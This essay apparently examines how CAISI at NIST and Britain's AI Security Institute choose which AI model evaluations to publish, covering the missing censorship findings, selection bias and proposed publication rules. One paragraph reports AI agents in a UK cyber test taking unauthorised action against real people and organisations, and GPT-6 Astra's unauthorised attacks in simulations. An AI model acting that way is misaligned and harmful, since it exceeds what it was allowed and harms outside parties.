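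In late November, the news item on CAISI's page at NIST was still the GLM-5.2 assessment. Four months had passed since the first version of the Kimi K3 report, about as long as the gap between CAISI's reports of December 2025 and May 2026. This lack of news alone is therefore weak evidence of a ban, and it could also reflect a small staff without a permanent director. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

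CAISI does test American models. According to Transformer, CAISI staff seem to have examined one of Anthropic's newest models in June, days before the company took it offline. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national-security grounds. Outsiders cannot check whether CAISI's results supported that order, but Transformer's account suggests the results had little influence on it.

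### Did Britain give China a free pass?

The former State Department official also argues that the international policy community has scrutinised American models while giving China "a free pass". The official cites as evidence that UK AISI's publications covered only American systems until 2026, and that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a standalone assessment from the institute.

The table supports a narrow version of this claim, that every model UK AISI named in the title or summary of a standalone evaluation before 2026 was American. The claim is harder to support for its whole record. In 2025 UK AISI was already measuring how far open-weight models lagged, so it was testing more than the closed American systems. Some of its earlier surveys describe the models they covered only as leading models, so some of those may not have been American.

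The imbalance doesn't show leniency towards China, because UK AISI was set up to study the most capable models, which were American throughout the period. It also had agreements with American developers that let it test some models before release. The British record, which includes a report on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations, is less comfortable for American companies than the American record. UK AISI has disclosed its own failures too. It published an incident report after AI agents in one of its cyber tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

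But UK AISI also leaves some results for others to publish. Transformer notes that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. UK AISI's own list has no separate report on that model, so the public has OpenAI's account of those findings but not UK AISI's.

### The missing findings on censorship

Khanna's main complaint was that CAISI no longer publishes what it finds about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The published reports support his complaint. In September 2025 NIST listed censorship among its main findings on DeepSeek. In December CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, and NIST described the model as highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The three later reports, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3, give no comparable result. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according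 to CAISI evaluation* summarises the V4 Pro evaluation as dealing with capability and cost. The GLM-5.2 report has sections on capability, hacking, agent security and safeguards, and the K3 assessment covered only hacking.

The instruction in the June executive order cannot have caused the first omission, because CAISI published the V4 Pro evaluation a month earlier, on 1 May. For Kimi K3, Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what the institutes could test. But CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it could have asked that model the same questions about Chinese politics that it had asked DeepSeek.

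Khanna called this a "refusal to publish", which assumes that CAISI had findings to withhold. CAISI may instead have stopped running the test, and outsiders cannot tell which happened, as in Dye's account of silent managers. CAISI also did not clearly break its instructions, because under Trump's AI Action Plan it had to publish such evaluations only "as appropriate".

Because of this gap, a doubtful claim has already gone unchallenged. The former State Department official writes that CAISI has found Chinese models following the party line more closely with every release, in Mandarin, English and other languages. But Kimi K2 Thinking, the last model for which CAISI published such results, was relatively uncensored outside Chinese. Later models may be more censored, but CAISI has published no results showing this.

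### How accurate reports can add up to a false picture

Suppose a government institute tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds that three in each group will help with a cyberattack. It publishes only the ten reports on the Chinese models. Each report is correct, but someone who reads them all learns of three dangerous Chinese models and no dangerous American ones.

CAISI's reports are better than this because they include American models for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, shows that Mythos Preview is much better at hacking than the Chinese model. But the reports cover American models only on the tests CAISI chose for a Chinese one. If CAISI's staff found a serious flaw in an American model with some other test, they would have no report to include it in.

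Choosing which evaluations to publish by their results would also distort the reported lag. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind on average, and individual evaluations scatter around this with a standard deviation of two months. An institute that published only the evaluations showing a lag of more than six months would report an average of 7.6 months. If a new minister wanted to stress the Chinese threat and released only those showing less than six months, the average would drop to 4.4. China would appear to have gained more than three months, although only the choice of which evaluations to publish had changed.

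There is no sign that CAISI has chosen which reports to publish based on their results. It published the GLM-5.2 assessment, which was fairly favourable to a Chinese developer, while officials were arguing over whether to restrict Chinese models. CAISI is known to select reports by country and, since 2026, by subject. But outsiders can rule out selection by result only if they know which tests took place.

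### Rules for a test body

A public register would deal with that problem most directly. Before starting each evaluation, the institute would record the model and the tests in a sealed entry. It would unseal the entry when the developer released the model, so anyone could see if a report was missing.

Fixed publication dates would stop officials from publishing results when it suits them, or not at all. CAISI could evidently meet a deadline, since it published its assessment of GLM-5.2 within 31 days of the model's release and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British within seven days. A 60-day limit would have required the R1 results to be published by late March 2025. However, a very short limit would encourage less thorough reports, and the seven-day assessment of K3 contained only two tests.

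A legal right to publish would go further. None of the duties the Commerce Department has given the institute currently requires it to release results. Under such a law, its scientists could publish unless a security agency objected in writing to particular passages, and the report would state that material was missing and who had removed it. The NSA could still keep a working exploit secret, but it could not suppress a whole evaluation unnoticed. American road-safety officials routinely publish their crash-test results, though those are less useful to an attacker.

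A more modest proposal in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. A House committee took up the bill in June. Transformer expects it to protect CAISI from a hostile administration, but an institute with a legal basis and a secure budget can still have its reports held back. Some supporters told the Associated Press that moving CAISI closer to the White House might bring it influence and money, but the move would also put the decision to publish nearer to the people whose policies the results may embarrass.

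These rules could also reduce what the institute can test. Anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model and publish the results, but American developers lend their unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if every weakness became public within 60 days. Relying on developers' cooperation may be one reason CAISI's public reports are about Chinese models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed testing agreements. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website describing the agreements. The government has some leverage as a customer. CAISI already has an agreement to help evaluate AI systems that federal agencies are considering buying, and Congress could make a published test a condition of the sale.
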